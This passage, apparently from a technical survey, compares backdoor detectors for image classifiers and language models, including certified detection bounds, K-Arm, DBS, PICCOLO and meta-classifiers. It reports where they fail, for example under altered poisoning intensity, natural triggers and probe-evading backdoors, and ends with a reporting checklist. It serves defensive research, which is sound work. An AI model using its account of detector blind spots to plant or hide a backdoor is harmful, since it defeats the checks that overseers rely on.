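Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, designed an image detector with a guarantee about which backdoors it will find. It works as follows:

1. Take one picture from each class that the model labels correctly.
2. Add random noise to each picture 1,024 times, and record the share of noisy copies that the model assigns to each class.
3. Average these shares over the pictures. The largest average is the model's score.
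4. Train clean "shadow" models on a small set of clean pictures and compute their scores. Raise an alarm if the suspect's score is higher than nearly all of theirs.

In a clean model with ten classes, most noisy copies of pictures stay in their original class, so the score is near 1/10. If a faint trigger still works when noise distorts it, noise alone will push many pictures into the target class and raise the score.

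Let s be the score needed for an alarm, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and r the smallest share of noisy triggered copies that reach the target class, over the chosen pictures. The detector is certain to raise an alarm if the trigger moves each of these pictures by a distance less than

σ(Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − r)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. With the paper's σ of 1.14 for CIFAR-10, and supposing that s = 0.3 and r = 0.9, this distance is about 2.1. A faint pattern that moves a picture by 0.75 is well within it. A white 4-by-4 patch on a black background changes 48 colour values from 0 to 1, a distance of √48, or 6.9, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

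The guarantee therefore covers only backdoors with one target class and one small trigger that tolerates noise. If a backdoor is so sharp that r is below s, the distance is negative and the guarantee doesn't apply. It also doesn't cover the Southwest backdoor, because no small change turns a frog into a Southwest plane.

Xiang and colleagues also bound the false alarm rate. They let the defender discard the highest shadow scores as outliers, which lowers the threshold. If the defender aims for a false alarm rate α and discards a fraction β of the scores, the bound approaches α + (1 − α)β as the number of shadow models grows. With α = 5%, this is 5% if the defender discards nothing and 24% if they discard a fifth. For 100 shadow models, the theorem gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about 10% in the first case and 32% in the second. These bounds assume that shadow models tend to score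 higher than fully trained clean models, as they did in the experiments.

The table gives the results on CIFAR-10, with 20 backdoored models for each trigger. Figures in brackets are the shares the guarantee covered. K-Arm is the fast version of trigger inversion from TrojAI.

| | Certified detector, nothing discarded | Certified detector, a fifth discarded | K-Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid patch | 50% (5%) | 75% (25%) | 100% |
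| Faint chessboard | 100% (90%) | 100% (100%) | 80% |
| Blended pattern | 45% (30%) | 60% (40%) | 55% |
| Clean models flagged | 0% | 25% | 5% |

K-Arm had an advantage here, because Xiang and colleagues chose its threshold using models they already knew to be clean or backdoored. For patches, a clean result from the certified detector lowers a 5% prior probability of a backdoor to 2.6% when no scores are discarded, and to 1.7% when a fifth are. But with a fifth discarded, an alarm raises that probability to only 14%.

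The detector misses WaNet, an attack that warps each picture slightly differently. *RPP* (2026) bounds the false alarm rate for a different task, flagging individual poisoned examples. With n clean examples for calibration, the bound is α + 1/(n + 1), or 5.1% for α = 5% and n = 1,000. The bound applies to the average rate over possible calibration sets, so the rate for a particular set can be higher.

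### Backdoors unlike those a detector was tuned on

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested three detectors on models that had trained on the poisoned examples less or more intensively than in standard benchmarks. Two of the detectors, DBS and PICCOLO, search for a trigger by gradient descent. The third, a meta-classifier, learns to recognize backdoored models by their weights, using models already known to be backdoored or clean. The table gives detection power averaged over three kinds of trigger: a rare word, a sentence and an unusual sentence structure.

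| Detector | Task | Usual training | Less intensive | More intensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | Hate speech | 90% | 57% | 43% |
| DBS | Film reviews | 60% | 37% | 24% |
| PICCOLO | Hate speech | 62% | 40% | 53% |
| PICCOLO | Film reviews | 2% | 0% | 31% |
| Meta-classifier | Hate speech | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Meta-classifier | Film reviews | 50% | 73% | 33% |

Detection power usually fell, though it rose in two rows of the table. In a case study, more intensive training removed most of the gradient in a wide area around the trigger. Less intensive training left a gradient to follow, but the loss at the trigger was about 5.0 instead of 0.6, so a search that reached the trigger might not have recognised it. The triggers were the same in each case, so their rarity can't explain the differences.

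In the hate speech task, DBS detected 80% of backdoors triggered by unusual sentence structures when they were planted in the usual way, but only 15% when the training was less intensive and 7% when it was more intensive. In an earlier version of the paper, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) found that DBS wrongly flagged 17% of clean models in a standard benchmark. If that rate applied here, a clean result would lower a 5% prior probability of a backdoor to 1.3% for backdoors planted in the usual way. At the 7% detection rate, a clean result would raise the probability to 5.6%, because DBS would flag clean models more often than backdoored ones.

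An attacker could still add the triggers in these tests to any text. Berta and colleagues tested natural triggers. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers to put pictures of an unrelated group of objects into one of the ten classes, as if flowers were trucks, which is close to the Southwest backdoor. K-Arm's J was 0.36 on normally trained models, and 0 and −0.07 on two sets of adversarially trained models. In the tests by Xiang and colleagues, its J for patches on CIFAR-10 was 0.95. The two experiments used different networks and ways of setting the threshold, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a drop this large. On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, K-Arm's J was 0 throughout. Another detector, DFTND, classified every CIFAR-10 model as clean.

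K-Arm looks for one small pattern that works on many pictures. A natural trigger may have no such pattern, so we can infer little about how well K-Arm detects rare natural triggers from how well it detects patches.

Berta and colleagues did much better by comparing the suspect model's outputs on ordinary test pictures with those of clean models they had trained. J was 0.86 for normally trained CIFAR-10 models and 1.00 for both sets of adversarially trained models. The method needs the clean training data and the full training procedure, which most defenders lack. Many of the backdoored models also assigned other unfamiliar pictures to the target class, so the backdoor had changed much more than the attacker intended. A backdoor limited to one airline might change less and so be harder to detect this way.

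Similar problems appear at larger scale. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) covers more than 30,000 models and finds that existing detectors using no clean data fail on most pre-trained models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that activation probes may also fail on a different model family, or on a backdoor trained to evade them.

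### What to report

A report of a clean search should include enough information for readers to judge what the result is worth to them. The input distribution determines p, and the number of inputs limits how large p could be. The trigger model determines which triggers the search could represent, and the loss affects whether the search had a usable gradient. The amount of compute and the starting points help readers judge whether a longer search might have succeeded. The table gives an invented example for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

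| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Input distribution | CIFAR-10 test photographs, with no Southwest planes |
| Inputs and starting points | 1,000 photographs, and ten random starting patterns per class |
| Trigger model | One mask and pattern, in the same place on every photograph |
| Loss | Cross-entropy computed from the logits, plus a penalty on mask size |
| Compute | 100 searches of 1,000 steps each |
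| Threshold and false alarms | Threshold fixed in advance; 1 of 20 clean models flagged |
| Measured power | 18 of 20 patches, 11 of 20 blended patterns, 1 of 20 rare natural triggers |
| Backdoors not excluded | Rare natural triggers, triggers with several parts, and any kind not tested |

In this example, the clean result would lower a reader's estimate of the chance of a patch backdoor from 20% to about 2.6%, if the reader had ruled out every other kind. If the reader instead put a 20% chance on a rare natural trigger, the result would leave that estimate unchanged, and the reader would need other evidence or a check on each input at run time.
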